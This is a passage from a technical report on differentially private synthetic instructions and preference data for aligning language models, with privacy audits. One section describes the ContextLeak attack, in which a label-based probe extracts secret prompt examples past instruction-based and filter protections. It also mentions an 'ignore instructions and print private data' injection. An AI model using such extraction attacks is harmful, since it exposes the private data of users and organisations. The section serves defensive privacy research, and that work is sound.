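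One private text affects the score of every output in a batch. If each similarity adds at most c to a score and the batch has s outputs, removing that text changes the vector of total scores by at most c√s in Euclidean norm. The program therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of σc√s to each total before dividing by the number of private texts.

With 10,000 WildChat conversations and an epsilon of 1, σ was 52.5, c was 0.8 and each batch had 128 outputs. These settings added noise of about 0.05 to each average score. That is more than the generator improved over the whole run, in which its average similarity to the real conversations rose from 0.27 to 0.30. Training could still make progress because it used 200 batches.

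Similarity is also easy to exploit, since an embedding model can give a high score to text that isn't much like the original. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each output did what its public instruction asked, and gave a reward of zero if it didn't. In a test on medical abstracts, removing this check raised similarity but made the text less useful for training.

The researchers evaluated the synthetic WildChat conversations by training GPT-2 on 2,000 of them and measuring how often it correctly predicted the next token in real conversations. The results below are for an epsilon of 1.

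| Training text for GPT-2 | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by the generator before training | 33.0% |
| Written by an improved version of Private Evolution | 43.5% |
| Written by the DP-RFT generator | 45.0% |
| 2,000 real conversations, with differentially private training | 47.1% |

Removing the noise raised DP-RFT's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the limit seems to be how little the generator can learn from a similarity score. The reward may also favour typical text, because an output scores best when it is fairly similar to everything. On WildChat, DP-RFT's conversations matched the overall spread of real ones less closely than Private Evolution's did. The bank's assistant might therefore have many routine requests to learn from but few unusual ones.

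The last row of the table is for GPT-2 trained directly on real text, so it doesn't test Yu and colleagues' approach. Xu and colleagues didn't compare DP-RFT with a generator fine-tuned under differential privacy, so it isn't clear how much quality a company gives up by keeping its prompts out of training.

The published procedure may also have a gap, because it caps each similarity score from above but the proof needs a lower limit too. For conversations and meeting transcripts, the score includes two extra terms for mismatches in wording and length. If these terms can push a score far below zero, one private text could have more influence than the noise allows for, and the true epsilon would be higher than the stated one. A company that uses the method should limit the scores in both directions.

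## Generating private instructions without training the generator

DP-SGD needs access to a model's weights, which companies often don't have. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text. Chien, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *MAPLE* that no commercial provider offers differentially private fine-tuning through its interface. Other companies have the weights of an open model but too few prompts to train it on.

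Two methods use an existing model without further training. Private evolution uses the real prompts only to score text that the model has already written. In private prediction, the model reads the real prompts, but a mathematical limit keeps any one prompt from having much influence on the output.

### Private evolution, round by round

The bank first asks the model for a pool of candidate instructions, using nothing from the log in the request. For example, it might ask for questions that a bank employee could put to an assistant. For each real prompt, a program on the bank's own servers then casts one vote for the candidate with the nearest embedding. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts.

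The model then writes variations on the winners, either by rephrasing them or by filling in words the program has blanked out. In the text version that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, the winners and their variations form the next pool, and the prompts vote again. The winners of the last vote are the synthetic instructions.

Here is one round with invented counts, in which 116 prompts vote on six candidates and the program keeps three.

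| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a customer for a missing mortgage document | 61 | −4 | 57 | Yes |
| Explain fixed and variable interest rates | 38 | +6 | 44 | Yes |
| Rearrange a team's rota around an absence | 9 | +3 | 12 | Yes |
| Write a birthday message for a colleague | 7 | −3 | 4 | No |
| Write to a colleague who has cancer | 1 | +4 | 5 | No |
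| Write a poem about autumn | 0 | +7 | 7 | No |

The only vote for the cancer candidate came from the manager's prompt about chemotherapy, and the noise hides that vote. The noise also moved the poem above two candidates that had received votes from real prompts. The next pool might include the rota candidate and a variation of it about covering for two people on leave.

Yu and colleagues held one noisy vote, but here every prompt votes in every round, so the noise in each round must grow with the square root of the number of rounds to keep the same total privacy guarantee. Matching their stronger setting, an epsilon of 2.91, would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 for a single round, or about 4.9 in each of nine rounds.

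That limits how many instructions the bank can produce. If it wants 2,000 instructions and writes two variations of each winner, every pool has 6,000 candidates. The bank's 50,000 prompts then give each candidate about eight votes on average. With nine rounds, a candidate with no votes would outrank one with eight about 11% of the time.

The company that hosts the model sees only the opening request and synthetic text, and the privacy guarantee already covers the votes that shaped this text. But the bank has to compute the embeddings itself, because using a hosted embedding service would mean sending it the real prompts. The bank shouldn't send out the embeddings either, since software can recover approximate text from them.

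### When the model starts in the wrong place

The model can only vary what is already in the pool. Chien and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review about pizza, which is unlikely to become a review of a Japanese restaurant however often the model rephrases it. If the bank's first pool consists of recipes and travel questions, the prompts' votes will go to the least unsuitable ones, and it may take many rounds to produce anything like a question about mortgage rules.

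A better opening request would help, but Ponomareva and colleagues point out that researchers have usually known a good deal about the private data when writing theirs. They say it isn't clear how to write a good one for data that nobody is allowed to read.

Chien and colleagues' solution is MAPLE. Like ACTG-ARL, it has a language model describe the private texts by their attributes and then builds a differentially private synthetic table from the descriptions. This step uses a tenth of the privacy budget. For each synthetic row, the program picks the ten donated texts, out of 50, whose descriptions match the row most closely. The generator receives the row and these ten examples, and its output becomes the first pool for private evolution.

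The experiments used 29,000 biology abstracts and about 8,400 peer reviews of machine learning papers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the generator. Ordinary private evolution needed eight or nine rounds, while MAPLE needed two or three. On the abstracts, MAPLE's text had a MAUVE score of 0.68 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.74 at an epsilon of 4. With donated examples but no table, the scores were 0.49 and 0.57. In a comparison without noise, neither the table nor the examples helped much alone.

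These are single runs on long, formal documents, so they don't show how well MAPLE would work on short prompts from a company's staff. The stated guarantees are also weaker than they look. Chien and colleagues set delta as high as one divided by the number of private texts, and their epsilon doesn't account for the noiseless runs they used in choosing the number of rounds.

MAPLE also keeps private texts less secret than private evolution does, because a model has to read every text to describe it, and Chien and colleagues used a hosted model. The 50 donated prompts have no protection, so donors must understand that the provider will see their prompts and that the generator may copy from them.

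### What the clustering analysis proves

Earlier theory suggested that private evolution would work poorly on embeddings, which may have hundreds of dimensions. In the worst case, the data needed to match a collection of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 128 dimensions, halving the error could take 2¹²⁸ times as many prompts.

McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, prove a much better bound by taking the generator into account. A language model's variations don't spread out in every direction, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to anything it would write. The error in their theorem shrinks roughly in proportion to

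(εn)^(−1/k)

where n is the number of private texts and k measures the dimension of the space in which the generator's variations lie. McMillan and colleagues estimate an effective dimension of about 15 for typical text generators. If that is a fair value for k, halving the error would still take about 33,000 times as many prompts, but this is a worst-case bound and real data may be easier.

The theorem requires that variations have a reasonable chance of moving towards each private text. The pizza reviews show how this can fail. McMillan and colleagues also construct a case in which every path to the private data first leads away from it. The original candidate is always closer to the data than its variations are, so it wins every vote and the method makes no progress.

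Even with the most favourable constants it allows, the proof requires more than 1,000 rounds for 50,000 prompts at an epsilon just below 1. Chien and colleagues used at most nine, so the proof isn't a practical guide to the number of rounds.

The paper's other main result is more practical. The usual ways of choosing winning candidates can miss a constant fraction of the groups in the private data, even when there are only a few groups and they are clearly separate. Suppose 40,000 of the bank's prompts are about mortgages and spread evenly over 2,000 candidates, giving each 20 votes. Another 500 are about rotas and spread evenly over 50 candidates, giving each 10 votes. If the program keeps the top 2,000 candidates, mortgage candidates fill nearly every place and rotas almost disappear.

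McMillan and colleagues propose GAPE, a version that considers where the candidates lie as well as how many votes they get. They prove that it finds every group if the groups are large enough and far enough apart, and variations can reach them. The required group size grows with the square root of the number of prompts. For the bank, at an epsilon near 1, it is at least about 860 prompts, ignoring constant factors. The 3,000 prompts that quote the price list could form such a group, so GAPE may reproduce the prices too. On real text, GAPE was competitive with existing versions and covered more of the data in several settings.

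### Results on conversations and instructions

Few experiments have used the kind of text that alignment data contains. In *Struct-Bench*, Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and generated 600 synthetic ones with each method, at an epsilon of 4 for the private methods. In the table, precision is the share of synthetic conversations that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real conversations that have a similar synthetic one. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on the synthetic conversations labelled real ones.

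| Method | Precision | Recall | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instructions only, no private data | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, private evolution | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2, private fine-tuning, then instructions | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only, no private data | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, private evolution | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Private evolution helped GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, but it barely changed GPT-4o's usefulness for the classifier and almost halved its recall. The voting made GPT-4o's conversations more typical and less varied. A company with a strong model should therefore compare private evolution with asking the model for instructions directly, which uses no private data.

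Part of the problem was that the model varied whole conversations by filling in blanks, which kept each one on its original subject. In another test with Llama 3 8B, recall improved when the model varied only the user's questions and wrote new answers to them. The exact privacy level in these experiments is uncertain because the researchers state a delta of zero, which Gaussian noise can't provide.

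Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, ran private evolution with GPT-2 on two larger collections of around a million texts each, one of chatbot conversations and one of instructions. They generated 3,000 texts from each and measured recall only for common texts, those with at least about 100 close neighbours. At an epsilon of 4, recall was 0.80 for the conversations and 0.60 for the instructions, the same as with no noise.

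Bao and colleagues explain that a vote shows how many prompts are near a candidate but not how the candidate should change. Less noise makes the count more accurate, but the model still has no guidance on what to write next. If they are right, a company gains little by accepting a weaker privacy guarantee.

Some of their other figures for private evolution are inconsistent. On the instructions, 98% of the synthetic texts were supposedly within a distance of 0.75 of a real one, yet the average distance was 0.84. For both figures to hold, the remaining 2% would need an average distance of about 5, while unrelated text scored only 1.42.

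Their own method replaces the repeated votes with a single noisy summary. It divides the embedding space into regions, discards those with too few prompts, and releases a noisy average of the embeddings in each remaining region. A separate model turns each average back into text, and GPT-2 paraphrases the result. At an epsilon of 4, recall was 0.82 for the conversations and 0.71 for the instructions, and it rose with less noise. But on restaurant and shop reviews, a classifier trained on the output reached at most 35% accuracy at that epsilon, compared with 49% for private evolution. Discarding small regions would help keep the bank's merger private, since it appears in only six prompts.

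### Private prediction

Private prediction includes the real prompts in the model's input. The bank divides its log into batches and uses each batch to write one synthetic instruction. For a batch of 250 prompts, it makes 250 separate requests, each containing one real prompt and asking for something similar. In each request, the model gives every possible next token a score. The program limits the scores, averages them across the requests, and picks one token at random, with higher averages making a token more likely. It adds that token to all 250 requests and repeats the process for the next one, as *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) describes.

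If zᵢ(w) is the score that token w gets in request i, the average for a batch of B prompts is

z̄(w) = (1/B) · Σ clip(zᵢ(w), −c, c)

and the program picks w with a probability proportional to exp(z̄(w)/τ). The clip function moves any score outside the range from −c to c to the nearest end of the range. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is.

Suppose c is 10 and τ is 1. In the request that contains the manager's prompt, "chemotherapy" may get a very high score, but clipping reduces it to 10. This adds 10/250 = 0.04 to the average, which raises the word's odds by about 4% against any word that scores zero in that request. In general, removing one prompt changes the probability of any token by at most a factor of e^(2c/(Bτ)), which gives an epsilon of 0.08 per token here. The program doesn't have to add noise because the random choice of token already provides the privacy, as *Differentially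 Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) explains.

Every generated token adds to the privacy loss, measured by epsilon. For a 100-token instruction, simple addition gives an epsilon of 8. More careful accounting lowers this to about 2.2 at Yu and colleagues' delta, and gives about 4.6 for a 400-token instruction. With a privately trained generator, epsilon does not grow with the number of tokens generated.

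Generating more instructions doesn't raise epsilon if each prompt belongs to only one batch. However, 50,000 prompts in batches of 250 would then produce only 200 instructions. Each 100-token instruction would also take 25,000 next-token predictions instead of 100.

Smaller batches would produce more text, but they need tighter clipping for the same guarantee. *InvisibleInk* (2025) describes how clipping too tightly flattens the differences between scores, which makes unlikely tokens too probable and turns the text into nonsense. Its method also computes the model's scores without any private text and centres the clipping range on those. Most words in a sentence are predictable without the private prompts, so the scores with and without the prompts tend to be close, and a narrow range distorts them less.

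How the bank batches its prompts also affects the quality and privacy of the output. Ponomareva and colleagues report that ordinary private prediction represents the original data poorly, and that grouping similar texts improves it. Predictions from a batch of mortgage prompts can converge on a sensible next word, whereas those from a random batch are likely to converge only on something bland. But predictions from a batch of price-list prompts could also converge on the prices. To protect each employee, the bank would have to put all of that employee's prompts into the same request.

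The method needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, so it can't run through an interface that returns only text. The company that runs the model also receives every real prompt in full, because the privacy guarantee covers only the finished text. A bank that can't send its prompt log to an outside firm would have to run an open model itself.

### Testing protections for examples in a prompt

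Some companies put private examples in a prompt and rely on an instruction not to reveal them. *ContextLeak* tested such instructions, along with a stronger protection in which GPT-5 checked each answer and replaced it with "None" if it found a leak. In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 sorted sentences into two classes.

An ordinary attack, which told the model to ignore its instructions and print its private data, failed against the GPT-5 check. The ContextLeak attack succeeded against every protection on all three models. It asked the model to give one label if a planted string was among the examples and the other label if it wasn't. The answer contained no private text for the filter to block, but it revealed whether the string was there.

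The researchers also tested two differentially private methods. One takes a noisy vote among labels from separate groups of examples. The other averages the embeddings of several answers, adds noise, and returns the closest answer from a set that the model wrote without private data. Leakage from both rose with epsilon, as the theory predicts. Even without noise, both methods gave worse answers than an unprotected model, because splitting the examples into groups and combining the results loses information.

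These tests gave the attacker the combined result before it became a final answer, and they didn't cover private prediction of text one token at a time. They are still good evidence against relying on instructions or a filter. Private evolution has had even less testing. Chien and colleagues say that existing audits of synthetic text, including Meeus and colleagues', don't directly apply to it.

### Choosing a method by access and data size

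Ponomareva and colleagues compare the two methods with a generator trained under differential privacy.

| | Trained generator | Private evolution | Private prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Text output | Scores for each next token |
| Main computing cost | Training, then ordinary generation | Rounds × variations per winner | One request per group of private examples, for every token |
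| Fewer than 5,000 prompts | Not recommended | Preferred | Not recommended |
| More than 10,000 prompts | Preferred | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Amount of output | Unlimited, with diminishing returns | Usually no more texts than there are private prompts | About 25 texts of 200 tokens per 1,000 prompts, at ε = 10 |
| Private text unlike the model's original training data | Copes well | Copes badly | In between |
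| Epsilon below 1 | Not recommended | Preferred | Not recommended |

They expect the trained generator to give the best quality when a company has enough prompts, computing power and engineering time. With 50,000 prompts, the bank should therefore train one if it can. Private prediction is mainly useful for quickly prototyping short texts. It produces its first example sooner than the other methods, and a checker with access to the log can compare each output with the batch used to generate it.

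Private evolution suits a small subsidiary with, say, 800 prompts. At eight votes per candidate, those prompts would support a pool of 100 candidates and about 33 finished instructions. The subsidiary could then ask the model for hundreds of variations without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the variations would cover only the same subjects. Ponomareva and colleagues add that each prompt can be used for voting as it arrives and then deleted, so a company could use this method without keeping a log.

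## What privacy protection costs in alignment quality

In the best direct test so far, by Yu and colleagues, differential privacy made the customized model only slightly worse. They had plenty of data, used a fairly high epsilon, and scored each model on its average quality. Quality could drop more for a company with a smaller prompt log, and much more on unusual requests, which hardly affect an average.

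### The main experiment

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on several sets of 180,000 instructions, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They compared each model with one trained on 180,000 public FLAN instructions. Both models answered 800 held-out Chatbot Arena prompts, and GPT-4 picked the better answer to each. The table's last column shows how much of the improvement from real prompts each method kept, with the FLAN model at 0% and the model trained on real prompts at 100%.

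| Training instructions | Epsilon | MAUVE | Win rate | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | None needed | 0.124 | 50% | 0% |
| Real prompts | No privacy | – | 68.9% | 100% |
| Synthetic, after selection | 5.98 | 0.975 | 67.8% | 94% |
| Synthetic, after selection | 2.91 | 0.967 | 65.6% | 83% |
| Synthetic, no selection | 5.94 | 0.912 | 62.7% | 67% |
| Real prompts, private training | 5.94 | – | 60.7% | 57% |

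At an epsilon of 5.98, the private model scored 1.1 points lower than the model trained on real prompts. When GPT-4 compared the two, the private model won 48.0% of the time. With 800 test prompts, chance could easily explain a shortfall of two points from 50%. Using 300,000 synthetic instructions instead of 180,000 raised the win rate to 49.1% without any further loss of privacy.

Selecting instructions to match the log's mix of subjects affected model quality more than epsilon did. The selected instructions at an epsilon of 2.91 produced a better model than the unselected ones at 5.94.

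The loss was larger on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 public test prompts. The model trained on real prompts without privacy protection beat an older OpenAI model 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on private synthetic instructions at ε = 5.98. The model trained privately on real prompts scored 64.9%, barely above FLAN's 63.9%.

Yu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5. Rewards and win rates followed almost the same curves with private synthetic instructions as with real ones, while FLAN instructions gave worse results. Late in training, the win rate fell even as rewards rose, because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The reward model came from public preference data, so the experiment measured how much quality is lost by protecting prompts, but not how much would be lost by protecting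 people's ratings.

### Why synthetic prompts beat private training on real ones

Private training on real prompts and answers did 7.1 points worse than the synthetic method at almost the same epsilon. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of protecting long answers, but that is probably only part of the explanation.

Without selection, the synthetic method was 2.0 points ahead, and selection added the other 5.1. The generator also had 13 billion parameters, while the model trained directly on real prompts had 7 billion. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the larger model was a better private generator, so a comparison at equal sizes might show a smaller gap.

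### How far the result carries in 2026

LLaMA and Phi-1.5 date from 2023. Newer models answer much better before any customization, so real prompts may improve them less, and protecting those prompts may reduce alignment quality less. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared models' answers with the ones people had preferred. Before any further training, the older Pythia-2.8B won 2% of these comparisons and the newer Qwen-3-4B won 48%.

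FLAN is also a weak baseline today because its instructions come from classic language-processing exercises and look very little like real prompts. A bank could now describe its employees' jobs to a strong model and ask it to write realistic requests. If such a baseline had scored 65% in Yu and colleagues' test, the private instructions at 2.91 would have added almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues kept only the first prompt of each English conversation and removed conversations flagged as inappropriate, so their win rates don't measure how well the method works for other languages or for safety. GPT-4 also judges whether an answer is clear and helpful better than it judges whether the answer gets a bank's mortgage rules right.

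The bank has 50,000 prompts rather than 180,000, so repeating the experiment with 50,000 prompts and a current model would be very useful. The closest later studies measure other outcomes, such as next-word prediction, factual knowledge or preferences. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private fine-tuning in their survey, but this isn't independent confirmation, because three of the four people who wrote Yu and colleagues' paper also worked on the survey.

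### What an average hides

Suppose 5% of the bank's prompts are unusual. If the win rate on those fell by 22 points and nothing else changed, the overall win rate would fall by 1.1 points, the same loss that Yu and colleagues measured.

Differential privacy makes such a pattern likely, because noise that hides one prompt also obscures anything that only a few prompts share. If 40 of the bank's prompts are in Welsh, the generator may never learn to write Welsh requests, and selection can't add what the generator doesn't write. Selection can also remove rare subjects. With Yu and colleagues' noise, a cluster with five real votes has a 31% chance of getting a negative count and disappearing. With 20 votes, the chance is about 2%.

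Some methods deliberately exclude rare text. Bao and colleagues add a second guarantee to differential privacy, called semantic support protection. If fewer than a set number of real texts lie within a certain distance of a given text, the synthetic data should, with high probability, contain no text within that distance. This would help hide the chemotherapy prompt, but it would also exclude the only question about an unusual sanctions rule.

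*Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) compared the variety of word pairs in synthetic text from three models. For book summaries, the scores fell from 0.43–0.45 without differential privacy to 0.31–0.34 at an epsilon of 1. For autopsy reports, they fell less, from 0.37–0.41 to 0.33–0.37.

Privacy protection degrades the specific facts in synthetic text far more than it reduces the text's variety. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) described a world of fictional creatures in about 200,000 texts, with each tested fact appearing in roughly 200 of them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B as a generator, trained a fresh copy on the synthetic text, and asked that copy questions about the creatures.

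| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Real texts | 96.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% |

The MAUVE score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at an epsilon of 10, so the private text still looked much like the original, but it had lost nearly all the facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping may be responsible, because rare names and numbers have low probability under the model and so produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Private training directly on the real texts did little better, so most of the loss seems to happen during training with noise. Text from private evolution didn't help the model at all.

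In a second test, on news articles, training on private text helped with a fact only when about 600 or more articles supported it. That is about 0.3% of the collection, while 6% of the bank's prompts quote the price list. So the bank can't rely on noise to remove its prices, though the same noise may remove the names of its less popular products.

This test is harsher than most alignment work, because an assistant can look up a product's details instead of learning them from other people's prompts. But the result shows that the bank can't rely on a high MAUVE score to show that the synthetic data preserves rare content. The bank would need to count the Welsh requests, specialist tasks and safety-related questions in both the log and the synthetic data.

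### Leakage from preference data

Employees' choices between answers can be sensitive too. Someone who consistently prefers answers that favour a strike may reveal their view of a dispute at work. The prompts and answers employees rate may also contain secrets.

Many companies now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the customized model on the choices themselves. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, DPO minimizes

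−log σ( β · [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely π stays to π₀. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The model therefore trains directly on the text of both answers, whereas with a reward model it would receive only a score.

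*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts a program as memorized if a model can complete it almost exactly and a model that wasn't trained on it can't. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small Gemini model had memorized 17.6% of the test programs. When only the reward model was trained on the same programs, the final model had memorized 0.9%.

Two Gemma models trained with IPO, a method similar to DPO, had memorization rates of 18.2% and 19.5%. The comparison isn't exact because these were different models. The gap also nearly disappeared for file paths containing invented people's names, where the rates were 0.6% with IPO and zero with a reward model.

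A reward model doesn't protect text that the company has already used for supervised fine-tuning. Of 319 programs that a model had memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% stayed memorized after reinforcement learning. A bank that first fine-tunes on the preferred answers, as is common, may lose much of the privacy benefit.

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) developed a membership inference attack for preference data. It can test whether the training data included a prompt with one answer, or a prompt with both of its answers. They also found DPO more vulnerable than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments because it compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, and the actual errors could rank differently.

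### Private methods for learning preferences

A company can protect the whole record or only the preference label. To protect the whole record, it can clip gradients and add noise to them during training. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies a noisy optimizer at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. If the same records are used in several stages, each stage adds to the total epsilon.

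Results for this approach vary. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, applied DP-SGD to DPO on a public set of 161,000 preferences. Even at an epsilon of 16, the model ranked only 55% of new pairs correctly, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% by guessing. But Gao and Yang used the same collection with a different model and lost only two points of win rate at an epsilon of 4. Jiang and colleagues' result may overstate the loss in quality because they used batches of 64, far smaller than private training usually needs.

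Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, creates synthetic preferences. It represents each private record by the difference between the embeddings of its two answers. It then groups similar differences and trains a small scoring model for each group, using differential privacy for both steps. A language model writes five answers to each public prompt, and a scoring model picks the best and worst. The table shows how often the customized model, after DPO, beat the answers people preferred. The private data contained about 14,000 preferences, which is closer to what one customer might have.

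| Customized model | Before training | Real preferences, no privacy | Real preferences, ε = 4 | Synthetic, ε = 4, Qwen answers | Synthetic, ε = 4, Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.2% | 59.4% | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.3% | 33.9% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.2% | 59.1% | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

The synthetic preferences sometimes beat real ones used without privacy protection, but this doesn't mean that privacy improves alignment. For two of the three models, the result depended heavily on which language model wrote the answers. Gao and Yang report that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same model to write answers. Even so, training a model on Qwen's answers without any private preferences would show more clearly what the private data contributed.

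Feng and colleagues' attack had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.70 against models trained with noise on real preferences at an epsilon of 4, and about 0.51 against models trained on synthetic preferences. However, Gao and Yang set delta to one divided by the number of records, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, protects only the choice between two answers and assumes that the prompt and both answers are public. Reversing a choice changes an example's gradient only along one line, so the method needs to add noise only along that line. At the start of training with an epsilon of 1, the program multiplies an example's loss by about 2.16 with a probability of 73% and by −2.16 otherwise. The average multiplier is 1, so the random changes tend to cancel out over many examples.

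With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of new pairs correctly at an epsilon of 1 and 59.4% at 0.5, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. In direct comparisons at an epsilon of 0.5, PrivDPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's between 40% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could guess people's choices. Ordinary DPO improved the attacker's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on new ones, while with PrivDPO the difference was below one point.

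PrivDPO would suit a bank whose employees rate answers to private synthetic instructions, but it wouldn't protect the chemotherapy prompt. Its guarantee covers one choice at a time, so an employee who rates 50 pairs at an epsilon of 0.5 each has a total epsilon of 25.

### How to measure the trade-off

The bank can measure how much privacy protection reduces alignment quality on its own work by training five models on different sets of instructions. Everything else should stay the same, including the base model, number of instructions, source of answers and training settings.

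| Training instructions | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Public, or written by a strong model from job descriptions | What the bank can get without using its log |
| Real prompts | The most that the log can add |
| Synthetic, no privacy | The cost of replacing real prompts |
| Synthetic, ε of about 6 | The cost of moderate noise |
| Synthetic, ε of about 3 | The cost of a stronger guarantee |

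The second and third models may memorize the merger, so the bank should train them on a locked server and then delete them, the non-private generator, and the generator's output. Because the two private runs use the same log, their combined epsilon could be as high as 9 if the bank releases the output of both.

Before training, the bank should set aside all the prompts from some employees for testing. If it set aside individual prompts instead, near-copies of the test prompts by the same person could remain in the training data and make the model trained on real prompts look better than it is. The judge should run on the bank's servers because it reads real prompts. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the test prompts, so detailed results should also stay inside the bank.

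The bank then needs separate scores for common, rare and safety-related prompts. It could define rare prompts as those on tasks that fewer than 10 employees have asked about, plus those in less common languages. If the log may contain too few of these, specialists can write more. Specialists should also write the safety prompts, such as a request to get around a money-laundering check or a message from an employee in distress. Each harmful request should be paired with a similar harmless one, because refusing both is also a failure. Written rules are a better way to score the safety prompts than a win rate. A person should check a sample of the judge's decisions in every group.

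Small test sets can't detect small losses. With 800 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points either way. With 200 it is about 7, and with 50 about 14. The bank should also repeat the private runs with fresh noise if it can, since the result of one run may be unusually good or bad by chance.

For each group of prompts, the share of the log's benefit that survives is

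(private score − public score) / (real-prompt score − public score)

If the public and real-prompt scores are nearly equal, this ratio means little, and the bank has no good reason to use its log. Otherwise, before seeing the results, the bank should decide how large a loss it will accept in each group.

Suppose the model at an epsilon of 3 keeps 90% of the benefit on common prompts but only 20% on rare ones. Raising epsilon would weaken everyone's protection, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest it might not bring back the rare content. The bank could instead ask a few specialists and Welsh speakers, who know that others will read what they write, to write training prompts with invented details.

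## Auditing the dataset and the model before release

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the code clips and adds noise correctly, and filtering and rewriting come with no guarantee. The synthetic instructions and the customized model should therefore both be tested with privacy attacks before the bank shares the instructions or opens the model to staff. In June 2026, Mitchell and colleagues at Google published an attack on synthetic text that is much stronger than one based on counting word pairs, and most of their procedure would work on a prompt log.

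### The procedure

The tester starts by writing canaries. Mitchell and colleagues asked the instruction-following version of their base model for emails that staff at a large American energy company might have sent around 2000, with enough detail to make each one unique. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. At 0.8, the model wrote a believable note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email started sensibly and drifted into nonsense, and at 3, an email mixed alphabets almost from the first line.

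Testers can write these canaries from a description of the kind of text needed, without using any private data. They can read the canaries freely and plant many copies without making any real person's text easier to memorize.

For each temperature, the researchers wrote 6,000 canaries and planted a random 3,000 among about 466,000 Enron emails. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the combined dataset with LoRA and sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from it. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original Gemma on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to the unplanted ones.

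A language model trained on the whole set can pick up many small changes in word choice that word-pair counts miss.

The paper's pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the inputs to the second model's training, but the text describes training on the synthetic data alone. The text must be right, because a model trained on the canaries themselves would assign them higher probability even if the synthetic emails had leaked nothing.

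### The score and the two bell curves

Each canary gets a score:

score = log P(canary | second model) − log P(canary | original model)

Subtracting the second term corrects for text that any model could easily predict. To audit the generator, the tester uses it in place of the second model.

Unplanted canaries may gain probability too, because the second model has learned how Enron's staff wrote, so the tester checks whether the planted ones gained more. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of the same width, μ (mu) is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When μ is zero, the curves coincide and the attacker can only guess whether a canary was planted. The table shows what larger values would mean.

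| μ | Planted canaries found at a 1% false positive rate | At a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 28% |
| 1.35 | 16% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 57% | 89% |

To estimate μ, the tester picks a score threshold, measures the two error rates and calculates

μ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. An attack that finds 75% of planted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of the others has a μ of 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as the level where leakage becomes concerning. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that canary scores approach a bell curve in a common form of private training, but the proof doesn't cover scores from a second model.

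Real curves are less regular, so Mitchell and colleagues try every threshold that leaves at least 30 canaries on each side and report the largest μ. They adjust the error rates slightly so that a perfect attack on their 3,000 pairs gives a μ of 7.17 instead of infinity.

### What the attack found

| Canaries | Copies of each | Word-pair attack: found at 1% | Second model: found at 1% | Second model: μ |
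|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.50 |
| New, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 1.87 |
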